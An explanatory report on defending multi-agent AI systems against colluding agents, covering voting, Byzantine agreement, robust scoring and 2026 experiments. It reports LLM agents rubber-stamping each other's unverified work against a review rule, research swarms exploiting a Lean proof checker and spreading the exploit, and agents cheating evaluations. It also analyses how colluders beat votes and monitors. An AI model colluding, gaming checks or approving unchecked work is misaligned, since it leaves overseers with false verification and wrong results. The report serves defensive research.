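# Defending multi-agent AI systems against colluding agents: redundancy, spot checks, reputation, detection and audits

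## The system to be defended, and how colluding differs from failing

A multi-agent AI system divides a job among several AI agents, which exchange messages and check one another's results. Most agents today are programs built around a large language model. The checking fails when agents go wrong together, either by agreement or because they share a blind spot, and the system then presents a wrong result as verified. Defences include repeating work and voting on the results, checking agents at random, tracking their records, searching the votes for suspicious groups, auditing logs, and setting rewards and penalties.

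Suppose a company wants to buy a competitor and needs to review its 1,000 supplier contracts. For each one, the company wants to know whether a clause lets the supplier end the deal after a change of ownership and, if so, how many days' notice the supplier must give. The system has a trusted orchestrator and a pool of ten workers, which are agents whose results the orchestrator does not trust in advance. The orchestrator assigns contracts to the workers and accepts or rejects their answers. For some contracts, it asks three workers and accepts an answer that at least two give. For the rest, it asks one worker and has a second worker review the answer.

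The problem is older than language models. Builders of parallel computers mostly had to deal with hardware that stopped or corrupted data at random, and they caught the corruption with checksums, short codes computed from the data. A separate line of research, which began in 1978 in a NASA-sponsored project, studied how machines can reach agreement when some of them send contradictory messages. Without a trusted centre or signed messages, they can do so only if fewer than a third are faulty. Volunteer computing later gave work to strangers' home computers, as when SETI@home, launched in 1999, used them to search radio signals for signs of alien life. Sarmenta (2001) pointed out in *Volunteer Computing* that a hostile volunteer could take such a program apart, find the lines that computed the checksum and attach a valid one to invented data. By 2007 BOINC, the most popular volunteer computing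 platform, ran about 40 projects on more than 400,000 volunteers' machines, according to Silaghi and colleagues. Language-model agents are a new kind of untrusted worker, and *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) already draws on 197 works to survey the security of multi-agent systems.

### Four kinds of trouble and three voters

A random fault is a mistake that any worker might make on a given day, such as misreading a blurred scan. A dishonest agent acting alone returns wrong answers on purpose, or guesses instead of reading. A correlated error is a mistake that several agents tend to make together, with or without intent. If all ten workers run on the same model and that model tends to overlook annexes, they are all likely to miss a clause in an annex. Colluders coordinate, by agreement or tacitly, to get a wrong or unverified result accepted.

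Here is what each does to a vote of three on a contract whose true notice period is 60 days.

| Trouble | The three answers | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random fault | 60, 60, 80 | 60 |
| Lone dishonest agent | 60, 60, 90 | 60 |
| Correlated error | none, none, none | none |
| Two colluders | 90, 90, 60 | 90 |

Voting copes with random faults and lone cheats because a wrong answer is unlikely to get a second vote. Even if two workers make mistakes on the same contract, they will probably give different answers, such as 80 and 6, so no majority forms and the orchestrator can ask again. Correlated errors and collusion remove this protection. A correlated error makes the vote unanimous, so nothing looks wrong, while under collusion the honest worker is outvoted and looks faulty. Review by a second worker doesn't help either, because a reviewer with the same blind spot misses the mistake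 and a colluding reviewer approves it deliberately.

The protection also depends on how the orchestrator words its question. *A Scheduling Algorithm for Defeating Collusion* (Canon, Jeannot and Weissman, 2010) assumes so many possible answers that two workers who return the same wrong one must have colluded. That is reasonable for a long numerical result. If the company asked only whether a clause exists, two workers who independently made a mistake on the same contract would always give the same wrong answer. Asking for the number of days and the sentence that states it makes such matches much rarer.

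In grid computing, which pools many separately owned machines, correlated errors were mostly a minor concern. *Reliable Information Acquisition in the Presence of Malicious Sources* (Staab, 2010) gives honest machines an error rate of 0.00221, about one result in 450, and cites a measurement by Kondo and colleagues that found no general correlation between the failures of different machines. Staab's counterexample is the Pentium division bug, a flaw in one type of processor that made every machine containing it get the same divisions wrong. A pool of AI agents is much closer to the Pentium case, because the agents are often copies of one model. Yang and colleagues note that agents can also err together because they share a prompt, a retriever (the component that fetches documents for them) or a poisoned source.

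### What counts as collusion

Collusion has no universal definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts from economics and law, where the term generally means secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense, and widens it for AI to any unwanted cooperation between systems. Economics and law also distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Both can occur without anything we would readily call intent. After German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which Hammond and colleagues read as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. Two contract-reading workers could likewise start approving each other's answers unread, without ever communicating about it, if quick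 approvals brought both of them more tasks.

In grid computing, Canon and colleagues define "collusion" more broadly still, as any correlated errors, malicious or inadvertent, including those caused by a virus or a bug in widely distributed software. This definition is right for deciding whether to believe a vote, because three matching answers from a shared blind spot are no better evidence than three that workers coordinated. It works badly for deciding what to do with the workers afterwards. Removing a colluder helps, but replacing a worker that made its model's typical mistake with a fresh copy of the same model changes nothing, because the pool needs a worker built on a different model. It is therefore clearer to use "correlated error" for the broad class and "colluder" for a worker that coordinates.

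Telling the cases apart is harder because the system's designers want its agents to cooperate. Worker 2 asks worker 5 how to read an annex, worker 5 explains, and both correctly answer 60 days. If the two had instead agreed on 90 to save themselves the reading, the log could look much the same, with a question, a reply and two matching votes. The difference is whether the answer is right, which the orchestrator cannot know without redoing the work. It cannot rely on the wording of the messages either. Yang and colleagues point out that individually harmless messages can still carry coordination, and that strategic coordination can be hard to separate from the effects of shared models, prompts or sources. Forbidding all contact between workers would remove the messages, but it would also prevent workers from helping each other and would leave the shared models, prompts and sources in place.

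### How colluders behave

Staab distinguishes colluders by when they cheat. An unconditional colluder gives the group's wrong answer in every vote it takes part in. A conditional colluder gives the wrong answer only when it knows the group has a majority in that vote, and otherwise answers correctly. Either kind can camouflage itself by colluding only with a probability that the group chooses, which does less damage but is harder to detect.

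The pool of ten shows how much the condition matters. Suppose three of the workers collude, honest workers always read correctly, and the orchestrator draws three workers at random for each vote. In 22 of the 120 possible trios, or 18%, colluders have at least two of the three votes, and the wrong answer wins under either strategy. The strategies differ in the 63 trios with exactly one colluder, where an unconditional colluder gives the wrong answer, loses, and leaves a dissenting vote on the record, while a conditional colluder votes with the honest workers. With conditional colluders, the only disagreements are therefore in the 21 trios where two colluders outvote one honest worker, so an orchestrator that penalised dissenters would penalise only honest workers.

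Conditional collusion requires more of the group. Its members can find out how many of them are in a vote, but to know whether they form a majority they must also know how many workers the orchestrator asked, and the orchestrator can conceal or vary that number. They must also be able to communicate. Staab assumes they can because he has in mind a Sybil attack, in which a single attacker runs many identities. In the model of Canon and colleagues, members do not have to work at the same time. Once a group has decided to collude on a task, each member gives the agreed answer whenever it receives the task.

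### Measures

A fraction f of the workers, here 0.3, is dishonest. Each dishonest worker cheats at rate s, and the orchestrator spot-checks results at rate q. In a spot check, the orchestrator verifies a randomly chosen worker or result against an answer that it already knows or that a trusted party recomputes.

The error rate is the share of finally accepted results that are wrong. Without any defence it is f × s, so if three in ten workers cheat on every second contract, 150 of 1,000 results are wrong. The acceptable error rate depends on how the results will be used. A survey of typical notice periods is still useful with a few wrong entries, but a single overlooked clause can ruin a purchase. Sarmenta considers a computation of 1,000 tasks in which one bad result would ruin the whole. To keep the risk of that below 1%, the error rate per task can be at most 1 in 100,000.

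With voting, f and s do not determine the error rate, because they do not measure coordination. Sarmenta assumes that saboteurs decide independently when to cheat, though their wrong answers match when two cheat on the same task. A conditional colluder in the pool of ten finds a partner in 5 votes out of 12, so its s is about 0.42. If three saboteurs cheated independently with the same s, they would get a wrong answer past about 3% of votes of three, compared with 18% for the conditional colluders. A guarantee proved for independent cheats can therefore fail badly against a colluding group with the same f and s.

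Slowdown is the total work done with a defence divided by the work needed without one. Asking three workers about every contract gives a slowdown of 3, and recomputing one result in ten gives 1.1. Sarmenta instead defines it as the ratio of running times. The two measures agree as long as all workers are busy, but differ when workers leave or the orchestrator excludes them, because the others must then take over their share.

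A defence that names suspects can fail to mark a colluder, which is a missed detection, or mark an honest worker, which is a false accusation. Suppose a method marks four of the ten workers, and two of the four are colluders. It has missed one of the three colluders and accused two of the seven honest workers. Its recall, the share of colluders it found, is two thirds, and its precision, the share of suspects who are colluders, is one half. Staab combines the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.57 here and reaches 1 only when the list of suspects contains every colluder and no one else. The two mistakes rarely do equal harm. A missed colluder goes on corrupting results, while a false accusation shrinks the pool and raises the share of colluders among the workers left.

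### What a defence has to assume

Most defences rest on some mixture of four assumptions, and they differ a good deal in which of them they can do without.

The most familiar condition is an honest majority. Staab's method for finding colluders sorts workers into clusters by how they vote and assumes the largest cluster is honest, so if colluders were the majority, it would accuse the honest workers. Canon and colleagues assume only that honest workers outnumber any single colluding group. Neither condition makes plain voting safe, because colluders can still outnumber honest workers in an individual vote. Canon and colleagues simulated 2,000 workers under the rules of SETI@home, which accepted a result once three workers agreed on it. Honest workers were always the largest group, but they made up as little as a quarter of the pool, and as few as 70% of accepted results were correct.

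Permanently removing a caught worker (exclusion) also requires lasting identities, as does every kind of reputation. If a worker can come back under a new name, its record means little. An orchestrator that starts all its own workers can keep track of them, but many agent systems are open to outside agents or let agents start further agents while the job runs. An attacker who can add identities can push f past any bound. Yang and colleagues conclude that claiming a system is safe up to a given fraction of malicious agents is incomplete unless the system also defines who counts as a member.

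The defense also depends on who does the checking. Sarmenta assumes that the orchestrator is trustworthy, which was natural when the scientists who wanted the results ran the server themselves. In the contract pool, other workers do part of the checking, and a reviewer drawn from the pool may be one of the colluders. A reviewer from outside the pool avoids that problem, but if it runs on the same model as the workers, its errors can still be correlated with theirs.

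The assumption that fits language-model work worst is that each task has one correct answer that a checker can establish. This holds for finding a contract's notice period but not for judging how risky the contract is, because honest workers will disagree about the risk and the orchestrator learns nothing by matching their answers word for word. Even when a correct answer exists, a claim to have found something can be much easier to check than a claim that it isn't there. Sarmenta gives the example of volunteers searching for the key to an encrypted message. The server can test a claimed key in a moment, but to test the claim that a stretch of the search contains no key, it must search that stretch again. Similarly, if a worker quotes a clause from a contract, the orchestrator can look it up on the page, but verifying "no such clause" takes a full second reading. "No such clause" is also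 the answer a worker would give if it had not read the contract at all.

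## Experiments in which language-model agents colluded

In the contract pool, one worker sometimes reviews another's answer. Several experiments in 2026 gave language models a similar reviewing job and counted how often they approved work without checking it. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, nearly every pair of agents colluded, although nobody had told them to. Two later studies reuse the paper's set-up.

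### A rule nobody could follow

Two agents work through ten episodes. In each, they do separate tasks, such as testing code for bugs or querying a database, then exchange messages for five rounds. Each agent then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, the record of every tool call and its result. But each message is limited to 200 characters, so an agent can send only about 1,000 in five rounds, and the logs averaged 5,289 characters, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. An agent that follows the rules therefore has to reject.

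The reward favours accepting. The pair earns 10 points for each correct verdict, whether or not the reviewer saw any evidence. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it blindly earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), so blind acceptance earns more whenever p is above one half. The model studied, Qwen3.6-27B, solved about 87% of its tasks, so blind acceptance would earn about 8.7 points on average and rejection about 1.3. The better the agents are at their work, the more points they lose by following the rule. They also learn this over time, because after each episode they read whether their verdicts were right and write a private note about it, which stays in their memory.

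Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs. Rzeczpospolita puts the share of all episodes that ended this way at 66%, and says that in 79% of runs mutual approval became the norm. The models differed a good deal. Luo and colleagues rescored the published runs on ten of the fifty task sequences:

| Model | Episodes in which both accepted without the log | Tasks solved |
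|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |

Pairs reached this point by three routes, and Rzeczpospolita illustrates each with the model that used it most. Agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash negotiated openly in 90% of trials, agreeing in the chat that both would accept because the log would not fit. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually followed the other (62.5%). The first risked an acceptance, the reward came, and the second lowered its own standard. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents most often (68%) decided separately to ignore the rule, without discussing it. Economists would call only the open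 negotiation explicit collusion, and an auditor who searched the chat for an agreement would find nothing in the other cases.

Luo and colleagues used a language-model judge to label the agents' private notes. By those labels, all 100 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. When an agent had been rejecting, it accepted in the next episode 97.2% of the time after a note that loosened the rule, and never after a note that left the rule unchanged. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 63.8% and 11.4%. One agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing."

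Most of the work these agents approved was correct, but the collusion still did damage because the review let most mistakes through. When Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B themselves, 13% of the work was wrong, and 10.5% of all verdicts accepted wrong work. Two agents checking each other caught only about a fifth of the faulty results.

### Trying to stop it once it has started

An operator who discovers such a pair could stop the reward, replace one of the agents or erase their memory. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tried each of these on three models, using only the code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages. He let pairs play for the reward until both agents had accepted each other's work twice, saved the history, and resumed it several times with one thing changed each time. Because the resumed runs share the same history, any difference between them comes from the change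 or from chance variation in the models' output. Each model supplied 15 histories, and most versions ran for five more episodes. The table gives the share of those episodes in which both agents accepted.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
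| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Fresh partner for one agent, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fresh partner for one agent, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Blank memory for both, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blank memory for both, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

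Pairs of agents that never had a reward never colluded, so the reward is what starts collusion. Removing the reward afterwards did little to stop it. Even when told explicitly at the start of every episode that the reward had ended, two of the three models colluded almost as much as before.

The zeros for a fresh partner are misleading because an episode counts as collusion only if both agents accept. The newcomer always rejected, but the agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. Once the reward was restored, the newcomer often learned to accept too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs when one colluder stayed, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents started afresh. With Gemini, it re-formed in 13 of 15 runs compared with 4 of 15, while DeepSeek pairs colluded again in every run under both conditions. Collusion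 also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was built on a different model. These results weaken the case for exclusion as a defence, because removing the one worker that an orchestrator has caught leaves its partner in place, and an honest replacement may soon collude too.

The habit of colluding depends on the agents' memory, but an operator can't reliably end it by deleting one part of that memory. Without their private notes, pairs still colluded in 66%, 100% and 90% of episodes. Deleting the old chat ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, cut it to 45% for Gemini and made no difference to DeepSeek. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono let the agents remember only their last five episodes after the reward had silently stopped. They colluded in 24% of the first five episodes and in none of the next five, by which time every rewarded episode had dropped out of memory. For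 this model at least, collusion seems to have persisted because the agents remembered the reward, rather than through mere repetition.

Repairing the channel worked best. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, then planted a fault in one agent's work, with no penalty or monitor in place. The agent's colluding partner accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. He concludes that removing the cause of collusion ends it.

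That conclusion goes somewhat further than the test supports. Every trial contained a planted fault, so the result shows that colluders will reject bad work once a full log is available, but not whether they would insist on the log when nothing looks wrong. Luo and colleagues have evidence on this from a version of the game in which the log could be sent from the start. Under their more lenient check, the complete log reached the Qwen3.6-27B reviewer in 63% of cases, and 35% of all verdicts were acceptances without it. The reviewer therefore accepted nearly every time the log failed to arrive. Making a rule possible to follow is clearly an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will follow it.

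Colluding agents did not become generally dishonest. In another pilot with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether the full log had arrived, and a truthful "no" lowered its partner's score by 10 points. None of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a lie. They also accepted only 2 of 27 wrong answers that a partner had admitted might be wrong. The collusion stayed close to the one rule it had formed around, which makes it a smaller problem than a conspiracy between agents, but the agents would still leave the contracts unread.

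### Cheating and reporting in a group of 100

Studying how a bad practice spreads through a group requires more than two agents. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026) followed 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro as they tried to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. According to Kumari's *Can AI agents police each other?* (2026), the agents had a public message board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a channel for reporting problems. They were instructed not to cheat.

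The agents had honestly proved 37 of the statements when one of them discovered a way to get a worthless proof past the automatic checker. The method spread in about 27 minutes, partly through private messages and partly because the system copied every accepted proof into the library, where other agents could study it. The cheating agents then claimed to have proved all 34 remaining statements. About 9% of the agents cheated, and another 5% followed the rules at first but later cheated too, so a dishonest fraction f of 0.14 produced an error rate of 48%. The large honest majority gave no protection because acceptance depended on a single checker, not on a vote among the agents.

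The reporting spread too. About 24% of the agents raised the alarm, which means that they outnumbered the cheats, while 62% never noticed. One agent looked through the library after losing a difficult problem, found the fraudulent proofs, warned others and filed formal reports. Another confirmed the weakness by its own test and published a warning on the board. Several proposed repairs to the checker. None of it stopped the cheating, because the agents had no power to remove a proof, reopen a problem or block anyone, and no one was watching the reporting channel in real time. (Paying agents for reports, which comes up later among the incentives, would not have helped here without someone to act on them.)

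Competition probably made the cheating worse. The system permanently locked a problem once it had accepted a proof, so an agent that kept working honestly could lose the problem to a cheat. Kumari reports that some agents began honestly but changed course after seeing the system accept fraudulent proofs, treating whatever the checker accepted as the real rule. The pairs behaved similarly when feedback contradicted their written instructions. Unlike the pairs, the DeepMind agents were rivals who copied a method and didn't need to approve each other's work.

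According to The Indian Express, the DeepMind researchers argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones, and that designers should offer channels that people can monitor and audit. The same library and messages carried both the cheating and the warnings. But we can't tell from a case study of one group what would have happened without the library and messages, and with fewer messages the cheating might have spread more slowly too.

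Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes a more controlled test of copying, a set of 17 preregistered experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School. Coding agents faced a defective automatic test that they could report but were told not to get around. In one team experiment, 94% of agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rules, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, and warnings from other agents limited the spread. Most of the experiments planted the first violation, so they measure how cheating spreads but provide little evidence of how often it starts. Susceptibility also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 was shown a colleague's successful shortcut 84 times and identified the test as faulty every time.

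Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes a case outside a designed experiment. In July 2026, around 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation, and the effort came to include an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The research nonprofit METR (2026) investigated, but there were over a thousand very long transcripts, so it had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that it called often unreliable.

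### How far the task invited it

The design of Shi and colleagues' game largely explains how collusion started in pairs of agents. The researchers wrote a rule that no agent could satisfy, rewarded agents for breaking it, and told every agent that obeyed it that it had been wrong. Fresh agents rejected in the first episode, and without a reward they never colluded. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that critics raised a similar objection to a different 2026 experiment, in which models protected their peers. In the critics' view, that result may reflect the structure of the test more than emergent cooperation.

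The incentive to collude doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. All ten models solved between 82% and 91.5% of their tasks, so they faced nearly the same incentive, yet their collusion rates ranged from 14% to 85%. According to Rzeczpospolita, collusion between Gemini 3.7 Flash agents fell from 72% to zero when the researchers rewarded acceptance itself, which suggests that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as serving an accurate verdict. Rewarding approval directly may therefore be less dangerous than giving agents an incentive they can justify. This is a single test on one model, though, and other agents have colluded without such a justification. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret collusion tools in two competitive games, and the agents used them even when the description called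 the tools unfair and harmful to others. That design invites collusion even more openly, since it gives the agents the means to collude.

Agents in ordinary use can easily meet the conditions of the pair experiment without anyone intending it. Suppose the company scores its contract reviewers by how often their verdicts are right, and nine in ten of the answers they review are right. A reviewer that approves everything scores 90%, while one that refuses to approve a contract it cannot open in full scores badly and, if it remembers earlier jobs, will learn that refusing lowered its score. So before looking for colluders, the orchestrator's designers should check that a worker can follow the review rule and that following it doesn't lower the worker's score.

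Penalizing reviewers for approving bad work is less reliable than it looks, because a penalty that is large enough now can become too small once a model upgrade raises the share of correct work. Luo and colleagues consider a scheme that gives a reviewer +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. When 87% of the work is correct, accepting everything without checking remains the better choice until the extra penalty exceeds about 11. By the same formula, at 95% the penalty would have to exceed 36.

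They instead trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depends on whether the reviewer has the evidence. A correct verdict based on the full log earns +1. Without the log, a rejection earns 0 and an acceptance earns −1, whether or not the work is in fact acceptable. Collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, and the share of tasks solved went from 87% to 86.5%. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the partner did so in 69%. The training covered only one game with one rule. The method also needs a check, outside the agents' control, that the evidence has arrived. This check is easy to build for a log or a quoted clause, but much harder when the reviewer has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

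## Redundancy: giving the same task to several agents and voting

An orchestrator that can't judge a worker's evidence can give the same task to several workers and compare their answers. It doesn't need to know the right answer or trust any particular worker, but most of the workers in each vote must be right, which colluders or shared mistakes can prevent.

### How often colluders win a vote

Suppose a fraction f = 0.2 of the workers in a large pool are unconditional colluders, and honest workers always read correctly. The orchestrator draws three workers at random, keeps them from seeing each other's answers, and accepts any answer that at least two give. All three are colluders with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Exactly two are colluders with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, since the honest worker can be any of the three. Colluders therefore decide the answer 10.4% of the time, compared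 with 20% if the orchestrator asked only one worker.

For any odd number n of voters, colluders need at least (n + 1)/2 places to win. The chance that they hold exactly k places is C(n, k) × f^k × (1 − f)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k places out of n. The chance that they win is the sum of these terms from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

| Fraction of colluders f | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters |
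|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 0.4 | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |

A larger vote resembles the pool more closely, so adding voters helps while honest workers are the majority of the pool. Once f passes one half, each added pair of voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Even with an honest majority, the gains are slow. At f = 0.2, pushing the colluders' chance of winning below 1 in 1,000 takes 21 voters, and reaching the 1 in 100,000 that Sarmenta's example required takes 41. (A later section compares this overhead with that of other defences.) The orchestrator can save some work by asking two workers first and a third only if they disagree. With f = 0.2, the first two disagree on 32% of contracts, so the slowdown is 2.32 instead of 3 and the accepted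 answers are the same.

The orchestrator's odds are somewhat better in a small pool, because each colluder it draws leaves fewer behind. Three colluders among ten workers would win 18% of three-worker votes and 8% of five-worker votes. They can't win a seven-worker vote, which takes four votes. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (2021) analyses the same kind of draw and finds the reverse effect when most of the pool is wrong. If six of the ten workers colluded, they would win 67% of three-worker votes and every nine-worker vote.

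All these figures depend on the orchestrator assigning workers at random. Suppose two of the ten workers collude and the orchestrator asks three workers about each of 1,000 contracts, so that every worker reads 300. Under random assignment, the two colluders both read about 67 of the same contracts. If workers can pick their own contracts, the two can pick the same 300 and get a wrong answer accepted on all of them. In a large pool with f = 0.2, colluders who choose their tasks can win up to 30% of votes of three and 36% of votes of nine, so adding voters helps them. Letting workers decline tasks is nearly as dangerous, because a colluder can keep declining until it is assigned to a vote with its partners.

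### Voting without a trusted orchestrator

So far the orchestrator has counted the votes, and everyone has accepted its count. A network of agents that belong to different companies may have no such orchestrator, so the workers must exchange answers and count the votes themselves. A dishonest worker can then tell one honest worker that the notice period is 60 days and another that it is 90. The two honest workers count different votes and may settle on different answers.

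*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates the difficulty with generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. When a participant announces a value, a Byzantine agreement protocol guarantees that all honest participants record the same value, and that they record the announced value if the announcer is honest. Once every worker has announced its answer this way, the honest workers have the same list of votes and find the same majority.

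Three participants can't achieve this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose worker 1 tells worker 2 "60", and worker 3 tells worker 2 that worker 1 said "90". Either worker 3 is lying or worker 1 gave the two of them different answers, and worker 2 can't tell which. If worker 3 is the liar, worker 2 must record 60, because worker 1 is honest. Worker 2 must therefore record 60 in both cases. By the same reasoning, an honest worker 3 that heard "90" from worker 1 must record 90. So when worker 1 is the liar, the two honest workers record different values.

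The argument extends to t traitors among 3t participants. If a protocol could tolerate them, three participants could each simulate t of its participants and so tolerate one traitor among themselves, which is impossible. Tolerating t traitors therefore requires at least 3t + 1 participants.

With four participants, the honest ones can still agree if one is a traitor. Worker 1 sends its answer to the other three, and each of them forwards the answer it received to the other two. Each then takes the majority of the three reports it has received. If one of the three lies about what worker 1 sent, the two true reports outvote the false one. If worker 1 is the liar, the other three are honest and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

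Each additional traitor requires another round in which participants relay what they heard in the previous one. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that exact agreement takes at least t + 1 rounds, where t is the number of traitors. In the original protocol, a single announcement takes 9 messages among four participants and 156 among seven, which can tolerate two traitors. The contract pool has ten workers, three of whom collude, so it is just large enough to satisfy the 3t + 1 rule, but one announcement would take 3,609 messages. If all ten workers announced their answers, a single contract would take 36,090 messages, compared with ten if they reported to a trusted orchestrator. Later protocols use far fewer messages, but a trusted orchestrator still saves a great deal of traffic.

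The one-third limit applies only to unsigned messages. If worker 1 signs its answer in a way nobody can forge, worker 3 can't misreport it, and two different signed answers expose worker 1 as the liar. Lamport and colleagues show that with such signatures, the generals can cope with any number of traitors.

Agreement doesn't make the answer right, though. If six of ten workers collude, they can send everyone the same wrong answer, and every honest worker will record six votes for it. Lamport and colleagues observe that a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That is reasonable for a battle plan, but when honest workers are split over the length of a notice period, one side is wrong, and a single colluder can make it win.

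Language-model agents also reach agreement less reliably than conventional programs. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents running on Qwen3 models could agree on a number none of them had a stake in. Larger groups agreed less often even when every agent was honest, and a single dishonest agent made agreement collapse. A suitable protocol guarantees agreement in groups of at least 3t + 1 agents when up to t are dishonest, but the agents in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* failed to agree even in groups well above that size.

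*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Its language-model agents kept their consensus on school mathematics problems with as many as six malicious agents out of seven. The results probably differ because the tasks do. An agent can solve a mathematics problem itself and reject a wrong answer however many others support it, but it can't check a number that has no right value. Contract reading is like the mathematics problems as long as every agent has the contract and reads it.

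### Scoring the answers instead of counting them

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question and evaluator agents grade the answers. In earlier designs, a leader proposed an answer for the others to approve, so a run of dishonest leaders could hold up the decision. In DecentLLMs, all workers answer at once, and each evaluator scores every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or contains illogical reasoning. The evaluators then combine their scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the sets of scores. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

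The geometric median limits how much a dishonest evaluator can shift the combined score. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave the winning answer between 66 and 100 points, and one dishonest evaluator gave it zero. The geometric median produced a combined score of 88, while a plain average would have produced 79.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a system in which two thirds of the agents must approve the leader's answer, and 50 for one in which half must. They estimated those two scores by assuming that each system would accept an answer of a certain middling rank, rather than by running the systems, so the size of the advantage depends on that assumption. The evaluators were also much more capable models than the workers, so part of the gain may come from consulting better models.

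Jo and Park tested resistance to collusion on one question by adding dishonest evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The dishonest evaluators gave full marks to a dishonest worker and zero to everyone else. DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators but failed with seven, although honest evaluators were still the majority. The honest evaluators' scores varied widely, which Jo and Park acknowledge gives a dishonest group more influence. The bad answers were also easy to recognise, because the dishonest workers inserted advertisements and altered numbers at random. If a colluder reported 90 days when a contract said 60, an evaluator would have to read the contract to notice.

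### When most of the voters are corrupt

In *The Consensus Trap*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that a voting rule that uses only final answers, and treats all agents alike and all answers alike, cannot withstand a corrupt majority without giving up its protection against a corrupt minority. Suppose five agents vote, the correct answer is 60 days, and the corrupt agents all answer 90. If two agents are corrupt, the vote is three to two for 60. If three are corrupt, it is three to two for 90. The two patterns are identical apart from the labels, so a rule that picks the larger group in the first case must also pick it in the second, where its answer is wrong.

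To escape this, the system has to use more than the final answers. Liu and colleagues have the agents write a single answer together, each adding up to 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) before the next takes over. An honest agent can then point out a mistake while the answer is still unfinished, and every later agent reads the correction. The five agents produce five such answers, and the system takes a vote among them. (Another way to use the reasoning is to examine the point at which agents disagree, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes and the section on audits discusses.)

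In the experiments, the corrupt agents received a private note confidently stating that a particular wrong answer was correct. When three or four of the five agents had the note, writing together beat ordinary voting by 25.1 percentage points on average, across five models and six sets of problems. Letting agents read each other's complete answers and revise their own gained only 4 points over voting. The largest improvement came with Llama 3.3 70B on puzzles about tracking objects, where writing together raised accuracy from 0.8% to 89.1% with three corrupt agents. When only one or two agents were corrupt, writing together made almost no difference on average, though in one case it lowered accuracy by 17 points. In a timing test on one model, writing together took about 10% longer than voting.

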